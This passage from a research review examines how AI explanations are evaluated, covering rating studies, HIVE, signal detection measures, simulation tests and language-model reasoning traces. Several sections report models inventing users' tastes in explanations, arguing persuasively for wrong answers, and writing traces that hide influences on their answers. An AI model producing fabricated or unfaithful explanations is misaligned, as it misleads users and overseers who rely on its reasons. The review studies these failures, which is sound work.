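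Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a larger experiment that also measured what people learned. They asked 189 Americans to choose the age at which hypothetical people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money in total. Everyone saw the right answer after each of ten practice cases. One group also got actionable explanations from an AI agent, such as that someone with a long lifespan should wait because the monthly payments would be higher. A second group got placebic explanations, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run", and a third got none. Everyone then took a test of ten more cases without help.

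On the test, the group with actionable explanations was off by 2.52 years on average, the group with placebic explanations by 3.05, and the group without explanations by 2.87. The placebic explanations had taught people nothing, yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

People who felt that the practice had prepared them well, or that the explanations had given them insight, tended to make smaller errors on the test (moderate correlations of 0.39 and 0.32). Satisfaction with the agent had almost no relation to errors, perhaps partly because two of the three statements used to measure it were about enjoyment. But participants answered the survey after the test, which had shown them their error and bonus payment for each case, so people who knew that they had done well may simply have looked back on everything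 more favourably. Neither the preparation nor the insight ratings differed significantly between the actionable and placebic groups, so a developer could not have used them to decide which explanations to use.

People do not accept every bad explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to tell winning Eurovision songs from losing ones with an AI's help. Participants who received plausible but unfaithful explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those who received no explanation. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image classification experiment in which people underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to them.

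Both results show that content can matter, but the second is also another reason to be careful with ratings. Nourani and colleagues' participants had seen how often the system was right, but still judged its accuracy partly by how sensible its reasons looked. People would probably underrate a model that was usually right for reasons they found strange.

### Length, difficulty and invented reasons

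Language models can produce long, fluent explanations even without information about the real reason for an output. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) studied a film recommender that follows links in a database, for example from *Interstellar*, which a user has watched, to the drama genre, and from there to *Dark Water*. A language model wrote explanations of these recommendations from prompts that contained different information. Each of 216 participants saw one of five versions and scored its explanations from 1 to 5 on six statements.

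Only one version used the path the recommender had actually followed. Its explanations were usually a single sentence, and it had the lowest average rating, 3.12. The highest-rated version averaged 3.63. Its prompt asked for an explanation that would make the system transparent to an ordinary user, but included neither the path nor the user's viewing history. When prompts lacked this information, the language model made up the user's viewing history or tastes.

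Longer explanations got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.46), as did those that were harder to read (0.31). Length itself may not have impressed the raters, since longer texts can contain more useful detail. The version with the real reasons was also the shortest, so we can't tell from the study whether raters preferred longer explanations or didn't care whether the reasons were true. The participants were also judging recommendations meant for someone else, and might have noticed an invented taste if the explanation had been about them.

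Of the six statements, participants agreed most strongly (3.78 on average) that the explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations. Yet four of the five versions left out the real reason for the recommendation. So people's reports that an explanation would help them catch errors are poor evidence that it would.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested whether generated text helps people with hard-to-read charts and heatmaps. The 128 participants saw seven such visualisations, including a heatmap of a faulty circuit board and a chart of the factors behind a patient's risk of death. They saw each one both with and without a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. The text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction by 0.26. Average perceived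 understanding and average trust both rose for all seven visualisations.

Truss and colleagues did not measure whether participants understood the models better, could spot errors, or would accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones. They acknowledge that logical-sounding text may have created an "illusion" of understanding. People whose perceived understanding rose more also tended to gain more trust, but that would happen whether or not the understanding was real. A comparison with placebic (uninformative) text would have helped to distinguish real understanding from illusory understanding. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with the added text, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have read the text instead of puzzling over the chart, or just skimmed it.

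Besides an explanation, the text for the circuit board also included a result from an earlier study, in which heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That result could increase the trust of someone who still couldn't read the heatmap, and the circuit board was among the cases with the largest gains.

### Language models as raters

Human ratings take time and money, so some researchers use language models as raters instead. Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-ARENA*, had GPT-5.4 take the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an ordinary user and score thousands of explanations on eight qualities. To check the scores, they asked 48 people to rate explanations of predictions about whether a telephone customer would leave. The average human and model ratings correlated at 0.69.

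That correlation comes from 32 pairs of averages, for four explanations on eight qualities. It could be high just because people and GPT-5.4 agree that explanations are generally clearer than they are useful for making decisions, even if they disagree about which explanation is best. A developer choosing between explanations needs to know how well the rankings match within each quality. The correlations within each quality ranged from a perfect 1 for transparency to −0.89 for actionability, which is how much an explanation helps someone take the right next step. But two random rankings of four explanations match perfectly one time in 24, so each of these correlations is weak evidence of agreement or disagreement.

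GPT-5.4 also seems unable to judge faithfulness reliably. When Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared its faithfulness scores with the results of a type of erasure test, the correlation was close to zero (−0.13). The scores correlated much more strongly (0.66 to 0.75) with measures of stability, which test whether an explanation stays similar when the input changes slightly, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. The prompt named the explanation method and the type of model, so the scores may partly reflect their general reputation. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using such ratings for large-scale screening, but not as a replacement for human evaluation.

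Wardatzky and colleagues also had 14 language models judge their film explanations. On average, the models agreed with people that the version with the real reasons was the worst, but they ranked a different version first than people did. Grok 4.1 Fast came closest to the human raters, with a rank correlation of 0.41. The human raters hardly agreed with one another, so the models had no clear human verdict to match. Agreement among the human raters was between 0.04 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

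Matching human raters more closely would not solve the main problem, because a model that imitated them perfectly would repeat their mistakes. The language models already showed the same apparent biases as people, giving higher ratings to longer explanations (a correlation of 0.51) and to harder ones (0.53). They also preferred explanations without the real reasons. Wardatzky and colleagues suggest using large models to narrow a long list of candidate explanations before testing them on people, and checking separately that they are true.

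Language models can also stand in for users, as in *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), where all the participants were GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. By then, these models were no longer among the strongest. They answered questions about forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, sometimes with written explanations to help. In an earlier study, an automatic grader had scored explanations produced in the same way above 4 out of 5 for quality.

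The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of five experiments. In one, the models judged how large a forecast's error was. Their average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one written for a different week, although the increase from the wrong explanation was not quite statistically significant. In another, the researchers fed the forecasting system false consumption figures that didn't fit the season. The models recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without an explanation but only 15% with one. Those explanations were written to describe how the system had used the false figures, so an explanation can be faithful to a system and still make its mistakes look reasonable.

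Lukassen and colleagues use the term "quality-usefulness gap" for the mismatch between explanations' high scores and their lack of benefit. They think it may be larger for people, but their experiments cannot show this. Results from experiments with human participants are more mixed, since Shymanski and colleagues' actionable explanations did help people learn.

### The case for ratings

Ratings measure some things that matter in their own right, such as whether people can follow an explanation and are willing to use the system. A birder who finds an app's reasons tedious will stop reading them, however accurate they are. For similar reasons, Buçinca and colleagues value ratings of trust and preference, and they want researchers to use them alongside measures of performance.

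Ratings can also reflect larger differences correctly. When Buçinca and colleagues' participants made their own decisions, those who saw explanations rated the AI as more helpful than those who saw only its recommendations (3.78 against 3.26 out of 5). They also made more correct decisions (74% against 68%). Chu and colleagues' raters put the three kinds of heatmap in the right order. Ratings failed when the choice was between two reasonable kinds of explanation, the choice developers usually face.

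A low score for clarity is probably more informative than a high one. People can easily believe they understand an explanation when they don't, but someone who says they can't follow a chart is usually right. Truss and colleagues' study included a beeswarm plot, which uses hundreds of coloured dots to show how each input affects a model's predictions across a whole dataset. Without added text, participants rated their understanding of that model at 3.11 out of 5, the lowest of the seven. A company planning to show the chart to its managers would benefit from learning this early, and a short survey is much cheaper than an experiment with real decisions.

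Low trust scores are harder to interpret, because an accurate explanation of a faulty model, such as a heatmap that highlights the bird feeder, should lower trust. The same caution applies when people rate how helpful they find a language model's reasoning trace. To find out whether an explanation exposes mistakes, researchers have to include some wrong outputs and see whether people notice them. HIVE, a test for visual explanations, does this.

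## Testing whether explanations help people spot errors

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, showed people explanations of both right and wrong predictions and recorded which ones they believed. They ran 19 studies with 950 online crowdworkers, 50 in each study. Some studies used photographs of birds from 200 species, and others used photographs of everyday objects.

The studies covered four explanation methods. GradCAM produces post-hoc heatmaps. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the photograph, so its heatmap shows the evidence it used. ProtoPNet explains its predictions with prototypes, which are patches of training photographs, ten for each species. ProtoTree takes up to ten yes-or-no steps, each checking whether a particular patch is present. The full ProtoPNet and ProtoTree explanations were too complicated for participants, so Kim and colleagues simplified them,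 for instance by asking people to judge only ProtoTree's final two steps.

### The agreement and distinction tasks

In the agreement task, a participant sees a photograph with one prediction and its explanation, and decides whether to believe the prediction. When the photographs showed birds and the explanations were GradCAM heatmaps, participants believed 72.4% of correct predictions and 67.2% of incorrect ones.

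Kim and colleagues put this down to confirmation bias, because people given an explanation tended to believe the prediction whether or not it was right. But they had no comparison group without explanations, so they can't separate the effect of the heatmaps from any willingness participants already had to believe a computer.

The study had no comparison group without explanations because participants never saw the name of the predicted species. With neither a name nor an explanation, such a group would have had no basis for answering. If the screen had said "Evening Grosbeak", anyone who knew the bird could have answered without looking at the explanation, and the study would have measured knowledge of birds. But hiding the names makes the task less realistic, since a real user can look up the species and compare.

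In the distinction task, participants see four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and choose the right one, so guessing would be correct 25% of the time. When the model's own prediction was right, people chose correctly 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the model was wrong, accuracy with GradCAM fell to 26.4%, about the same as guessing.

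The 71.2% is less impressive than it looks, because participants could often tell from the heatmaps which species the model favoured, and when the model was right, that was enough to get the answer. When Kim and colleagues also asked which of the four options the model had chosen, participants using GradCAM answered correctly 69.2% of the time when the model was right and 53.6% of the time when it was wrong. Being able to identify the model's choice doesn't help the user of a bird app, who already knows which species the app favours and wants to know whether to believe it.

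Knowing what was in the photograph did not help participants either. In a version with everyday objects, Kim and colleagues told them the true label and asked them to pick the explanation that belonged to it. When the model was right, their accuracy with GradCAM was 49.2%, compared with 51.2% for people who had not seen the label.

Participants also rated how well they understood the explanation method, on a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. The average was 3.7 after the instructions and 3.8 after the task, then fell to 3.5 once they had seen their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better. Even just after seeing their scores, participants still valued the explanations. In a hypothetical choice, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it for a low-risk use such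 as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as self-driving cars.

### Discrimination, sensitivity and bias

Two figures summarise the agreement task: the share of correct outputs people accept (H) and the share of incorrect outputs they accept (F). The simplest measure of how well people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones is H − F. Someone who accepts everything scores zero, as does, on average, someone who tosses a coin. For GradCAM on birds, H − F is 72.4 − 67.2, or 5.2 percentage points.

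The difference has a weakness, which is that a gap of five points means more near the ends of the scale than in the middle. Accepting 99% of correct outputs and 94% of incorrect ones takes more skill than accepting 52% and 47%. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, deals with this. It assumes that each output gives the user an impression of how right it looks, and that the user accepts any output whose impression exceeds a threshold. The impressions from correct outputs form one bell curve and those from incorrect outputs form another of the same width. Two measures follow:

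- Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Zero means that the user can't tell right outputs from wrong ones.
- Bias, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative value means a tendency to accept, and a positive value a tendency to reject.

z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For GradCAM, z(0.724) is 0.595 and z(0.672) is 0.445, so sensitivity is about 0.15 and bias is about −0.52. The table shows this calculation for all four methods on birds.

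| | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Incorrect predictions accepted | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Difference (points) | 5.2 | 18.0 | 19.6 | 3.2 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Bias (c) | −0.52 | −0.44 | −0.35 | −0.37 |

People accepted almost the same share of correct predictions with GradCAM as with ProtoPNet. The difference was in the wrong predictions, so a study that tested only correct ones would have found the two equally good. But even ProtoPNet's sensitivity of 0.53 is low. If half the predictions were wrong, a person with that sensitivity and no bias toward accepting or rejecting would judge about 60% correctly, compared with 53% at a sensitivity of 0.15.

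These sensitivities are approximate because they come from acceptance rates averaged over 50 people. Suppose one person accepts 95% of correct outputs and 80% of incorrect ones, while another accepts 50% and 20%. Each has a sensitivity of about 0.8, but their average rates, 72.5% and 50%, give only 0.6. Averaging people with different thresholds can therefore understate their ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, so researchers who have each person's answers should calculate sensitivity separately for each person. The acceptance rates are also uncertain. Individuals varied so much that each rate has a margin of error of roughly six to ten points, and GradCAM's gap of 5.2 points could be due to chance.

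Calculating person by person is a problem when each person judges only a few outputs, because someone may well accept all of the correct ones, and z(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies signal detection to people checking AI-assisted work, recommends adding a half to the number accepted and one to the total. A person who accepts five out of five then counts as 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. The paper defines a "hit" as an error caught, not a correct output accepted. This definition leaves sensitivity unchanged but reverses the sign of the bias, so readers who compare studies need to check which one each study uses.

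### How much to accept

Sensitivity is always worth having, but the best level of bias depends on the situation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard formula for the best threshold:

β* = [P(right) ÷ P(wrong)] × [(value of leaving a right output alone + cost of changing it) ÷ (value of catching an error + cost of missing it)]

A user should challenge an output when the impression it gives is more than β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. If an AI system is right 75% of the time, and accepting a wrong output does as much harm as challenging a right one, β* is 3. A user with a sensitivity of 0.3 would almost never have evidence that strong, so they would do best to accept nearly everything. If accepting a wrong output did ten times as much harm as challenging a right one, β* would fall to 0.3 and the same user should challenge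 nearly everything. On this account, users over-rely on a system when they require more evidence before challenging it than the stakes justify.

For this reason, accuracy can rise without any improvement in discrimination. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the advice. A second group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, with a written explanation of each verdict and of the overall advice.

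| | Advice only | Advice, separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Incorrect advice accepted | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Right decisions overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′, approximate) | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Bias (c, approximate) | −0.31 | −0.56 |

The second group made more correct decisions, but mainly because it accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect advice. If the participants had accepted all of the advice, they would have scored 75%. Researchers who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that the explanations helped people judge the advice.

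Part of the effect came from seeing the two verdicts agree. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. Participants still followed the advice more when they could see that the verdicts agreed, but seeing them disagree did not change their decisions.

False trust, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, also depends on how often the system is right. The acceptance rates for GradCAM imply false trust of 48% if half of the model's predictions are wrong, but only 9% if one in ten is. Users can estimate from false trust how often an output they accept will be wrong, but it can't be used to compare users' skill across systems of different accuracy.

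### Appropriate reliance

All these measures leave out what the user would have decided alone. A birder who already thinks a bird is an Evening Grosbeak and gets the same answer from the app counts as accepting correct advice, although the advice may have made no difference. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore had people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They count only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, and define two measures:

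- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person switches to the correct answer.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first answer and incorrect advice in which the person keeps the correct answer.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never changes their mind gets the opposite scores.

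Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The advice was right for half of the 16 reviews, compared with the underlying model's usual 86%. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the advice was. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

| | Advice only | With highlighted words |
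|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Schemmer and colleagues take the self-reliance of 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. This is doubtful, because without highlights, participants gave up their first answer almost as often for incorrect advice (28.1%) as for correct advice (29.6%). They mostly kept their own answers whether or not the advice was correct.

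When shown highlights, participants switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time and to incorrect advice 30.6% of the time. This suggests some ability to tell the two apart, though the increase in AI reliance was only just at the usual threshold for statistical significance. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which adapts the two measures to advice from language models, divides the first rate by the second, so a ratio of 1 means people switch equally often to correct and incorrect advice. With highlights, this ratio rose from 1.05 to 1.27. Scores on the trust questionnaire did not reflect this change.

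Trust questionnaires often miss how people respond to an AI system's advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so stated reliance accounted for 18% of the variation in behaviour.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with highlighted features alone, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. A researcher who reported only one measure could have judged the examples a success or a failure, depending on which measure they chose.

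Asking people for their own answer first may change their behaviour, because they may be reluctant to drop an answer they have committed to. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those rates give a sensitivity of about 0.4 and a bias of about +0.6, a strong tendency to reject the AI's answer. HIVE's participants tended to accept it instead, perhaps because they had no answer of their own to defend.

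Schemmer and colleagues' two measures also miss shared mistakes, because they exclude cases where the person and the AI agree. If a birder misidentifies a sparrow and the app makes the same mistake, neither measure counts it, even though an explanation that exposed the mistake would be especially valuable there.

Berger and colleagues also analysed about 50,000 decisions from 16 experimental conditions in which advice came with explanations. They expected adding explanations to help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to make them accept advice more often, but found no clear pattern in either.

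### Simulation tests

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do, including where it will go wrong. Simulation tests measure how accurately people make these predictions, and researchers compare their accuracy with and without explanations. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for a slightly changed input.

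Early tests were flawed because people often saw an explanation of the same input they were asked about. Some explanations include the model's estimated probability for each answer, so participants only had to read off the model's answer. In the stricter forward test from Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for other inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. Half of those outputs were wrong, so people who always gave the true answer would score only 50%.

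The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation, and ten came back to try a second.

In one counterfactual item, the model had classified the original review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept the words about the funny moment. Before seeing explanations, three of six people correctly predicted that the model would still classify it as positive, and five of six did afterwards. The explanations had shown that the model gave most weight to the words about the funny moment.

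Such successes were uncommon. LIME, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, raised accuracy on the income model by 11 points, plus or minus nine. Explanations based on similar training examples raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by about 10 points, with a similar margin of error. None of the other differences was statistically significant. Since Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, one significant result could easily have been due to chance.

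Participants also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed "why the system thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the model better after explanations they rated highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. That range includes zero but also a modest benefit, and on the income data the highest-rated method, LIME, also helped most. The firmer finding is that explanations combining several methods were among the highest rated for both models, yet raised accuracy by only 0.3 points for the income model.

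Researchers now use simulation tests on language models' explanations of their own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) told people about a "robot" that answered yes-or-no questions, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. For example, if the first question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the related one might be about a sports car. People predicted better when they could read the robot's explanation, though the benefit varied with how the researchers had changed the question. The robot was GPT-4, which was already an old model by then.

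### Language models as simulators

Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language models acting as judges. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, since the stronger judge already predicted fairly well without them. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained language models to explain their own behaviour. The models gave confident, specific accounts of what would have changed it, but these were often wrong. The explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate than they were with the conversation alone. Before the training, the models' explanations had not helped any of the five simulators.

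A simulator may also ignore the explanations and do the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half of the outputs were wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would have matched the classifier 50% of the time. Yet simulators that saw only the task description and the names of the categories matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets. They tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier, so they could predict those mistakes without explanations. Adding explanations usually changed their predictions little.

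Instructing simulators to predict the model's answer rather than the right one may not work. The prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns the simulator that the model makes mistakes and that predicting the right answer "will NOT work". But when Poché and colleagues told their simulators to imitate the classifier, the simulators generally agreed with it less.

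Hiding the categories' names, as HIVE did with bird species, can fail if the explanations reveal them. Poché and colleagues replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", then tested a deliberately useless explanation that just linked Class_0 to the word "surgeon". It beat every real method because it let the simulator work out the hidden names and go back to doing the task itself. HIVE's heatmaps and image patches contain no words, but written explanations often name the answer, so a study of them could have this problem. Poché and colleagues recommend including a useless explanation of this kind as a check, and using more cases in which the classifier is wrong.

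### Participants and tasks

Most of the evidence comes from people with little experience of the subject and little at stake. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies in their review used lay people or crowdworkers, and seven used a simulated AI system. HIVE's sessions lasted between seven and fourteen minutes on average, which gave people little time to learn when an explanation is misleading. A birder who used the same bird-identification app every weekend might learn which heatmaps to distrust.

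Small groups are another problem, especially for comparing methods. With 50 people per method, HIVE can show that people accept many wrong predictions, but it can't reliably rank methods that differ by a few points. Cost is not the main obstacle to larger studies. HIVE's distinction study of GradCAM cost $70, and Kim and colleagues say designing the study and building the interface take more effort than paying the participants.

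Experts are harder to recruit. Kim and colleagues would have preferred to study bird experts choosing between methods for their own work. One dataset that Berger and colleagues analysed comes closer, with more than 100 dermatologists judging whether skin lesions were cancerous. The dermatologists were no more accurate with explanations than with the AI's advice alone.

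## Explanations written by language models

A heatmap comes from a purpose-built method, but a language model will explain any answer on request. The explanation takes almost no effort to produce and reads well whether or not the answer is right. For an experiment on trust, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave a language model exam problems with proposed answers and prompted it to explain why each answer was correct. Half the answers were wrong, and the model wrote explanations for those too.

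People are not very good at resisting arguments of this kind. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to defend a particular answer. When nobody told them the right answers, a model that had been wrong in every earlier conversation still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Arguing for the correct answer made the model more persuasive only when people were already confident in their own answer. The questions were hard (students in a pilot got 47% right), so most participants knew little they could check the arguments against. In a study of misinformation,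 Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations changed people's minds more often than honest ones.

An explanation written by one model can also mislead other models. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave several models the same reasoning trace, with any statement of the answer removed. On medical calculations, this raised the rate at which two models gave the same answer from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of those shared answers were wrong. Fifteen researchers also rated traces from four set-ups. Their ratings tracked agreement between models more closely than they tracked accuracy, although four set-ups are too few to establish a pattern.

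### Does the trace describe what produced the answer?

A model writes its reasoning trace before the answer, so the trace looks more like a record than a justification. To test whether a trace is faithful, researchers usually ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that the user prefers it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention it. In 2025, researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

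Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also depended on the type of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. The figures depend on how the traces are classified, since three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

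Young also searched for keywords acknowledging the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. The keyword search is probably more lenient than the main measure, because a trace can include a mention of the hint but no statement that it affected the answer. Still, the gap matters to users, who often see only the answer and a summary of the trace.

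These tests check for one planted influence and do not examine the rest of the trace. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to solve the problem. On easier problems, the steps may not affect the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares when an answer settles inside a model with when it appears in the trace. In nine fairly small models, the model often kept writing reasoning steps after its answer had settled. Such a trace can improve accuracy and still mislead a reader about when the model reached its answer.

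Asking a model afterwards what shaped its answer may not help, since *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models fail to acknowledge the influence of their reasoning traces. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes training methods that make the written steps matter more to the answer, and recommends that researchers test for faithfulness instead of assuming it.

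An unfaithful trace, like the random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, could still help people catch errors if the written steps tend to be visibly worse when the answer is wrong. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether it does.

### The false-trust experiment

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't check the answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that was no longer new.

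Each participant judged eight answers, of which four were right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four came at random from a larger set. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement, which gave them a reason to read carefully. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- Answer only.
- One-sided explanation, in which a second model, DeepSeek V3, argued that the answer was correct.
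- Two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not.
- Full trace, the raw text that R1 wrote before answering.
- Trace summary, a version of the trace that GPT-4o mini had cut to under 250 words.

The last column of the table is an approximate sensitivity calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| Condition | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust | Sensitivity (d′) |
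|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 0.54 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% | 0.39 |

The paper's tables disagree with one another by a point or so in places, but not by enough to change the picture.

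Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not those answers are right. Their figures for traces don't fit this conclusion well. Traces raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 points but did not change acceptance of incorrect ones, whereas a purely persuasive text should have raised both. One-sided explanations did raise both, but by 13.6 points for correct answers and only 3.8 for incorrect ones.

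Full traces gave the same accuracy as two-sided explanations and slightly higher sensitivity, although the paper also describes two-sided explanations as the only condition that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Trace summaries raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of incorrect ones, though by less than two-sided explanations did. False trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, contrary to the introduction's claim that traces and one-sided explanations increased it. The researchers attribute this rate, which is close to the 50% expected from a coin toss, to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

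People rejected wrong answers most often when they saw two-sided explanations, which could be reason enough to use them where accepting an error has serious consequences. With full traces, people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but their overall accuracy was the same as with two-sided explanations because they accepted more of the right ones.

The experiment is too small to settle most of these comparisons. Each condition produced about 100 judgements of correct answers and 100 of incorrect ones. If the judgements were independent, a difference between two conditions would have a margin of error of 13 or 14 points. The 14.6-point gain from traces barely exceeds that, and the 7.3-point drop in wrong answers accepted with two-sided explanations is well within it. The real margins are probably wider, because each person made eight judgements and half the problems were the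 same for everyone. The paper reports no significance tests for these results.

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants also said whether they could solve the problem. Those who thought they might solve it with more time did best with two-sided explanations (64.0% accuracy, against 47.4% with the answer alone). Those who said they couldn't solve it did best with full traces, which gave 58.9% accuracy and 43.9% false trust, compared with 56.7% and 45.9% for two-sided explanations. The paper recommends two-sided explanations for both groups, but the second group's results don't support that. These comparisons also use even fewer judgements than the main ones.

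### What two-sided explanations add

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), 80 crowdworkers checked factual claims with a language model's help. They relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. This over-reliance fell when the model explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false.

It isn't clear how the second side helps. In one of Palod and colleagues' examples, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the reasons against its answer described possible mistakes, such as forgetting to halve a result, rather than actual errors in the solution. A reader might notice that the objections were hypothetical and accept the answer, or might become more cautious. Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided ones lowered acceptance of correct answers by 6 points and of incorrect answers by 11, so general caution may account for part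 of the effect. Adding a condition with vague, all-purpose doubts would help to separate these two responses. Two-sided explanations could also be twice as long, because the prompt allowed 250 words for each side.

### Helpful explanations and accurate judgements

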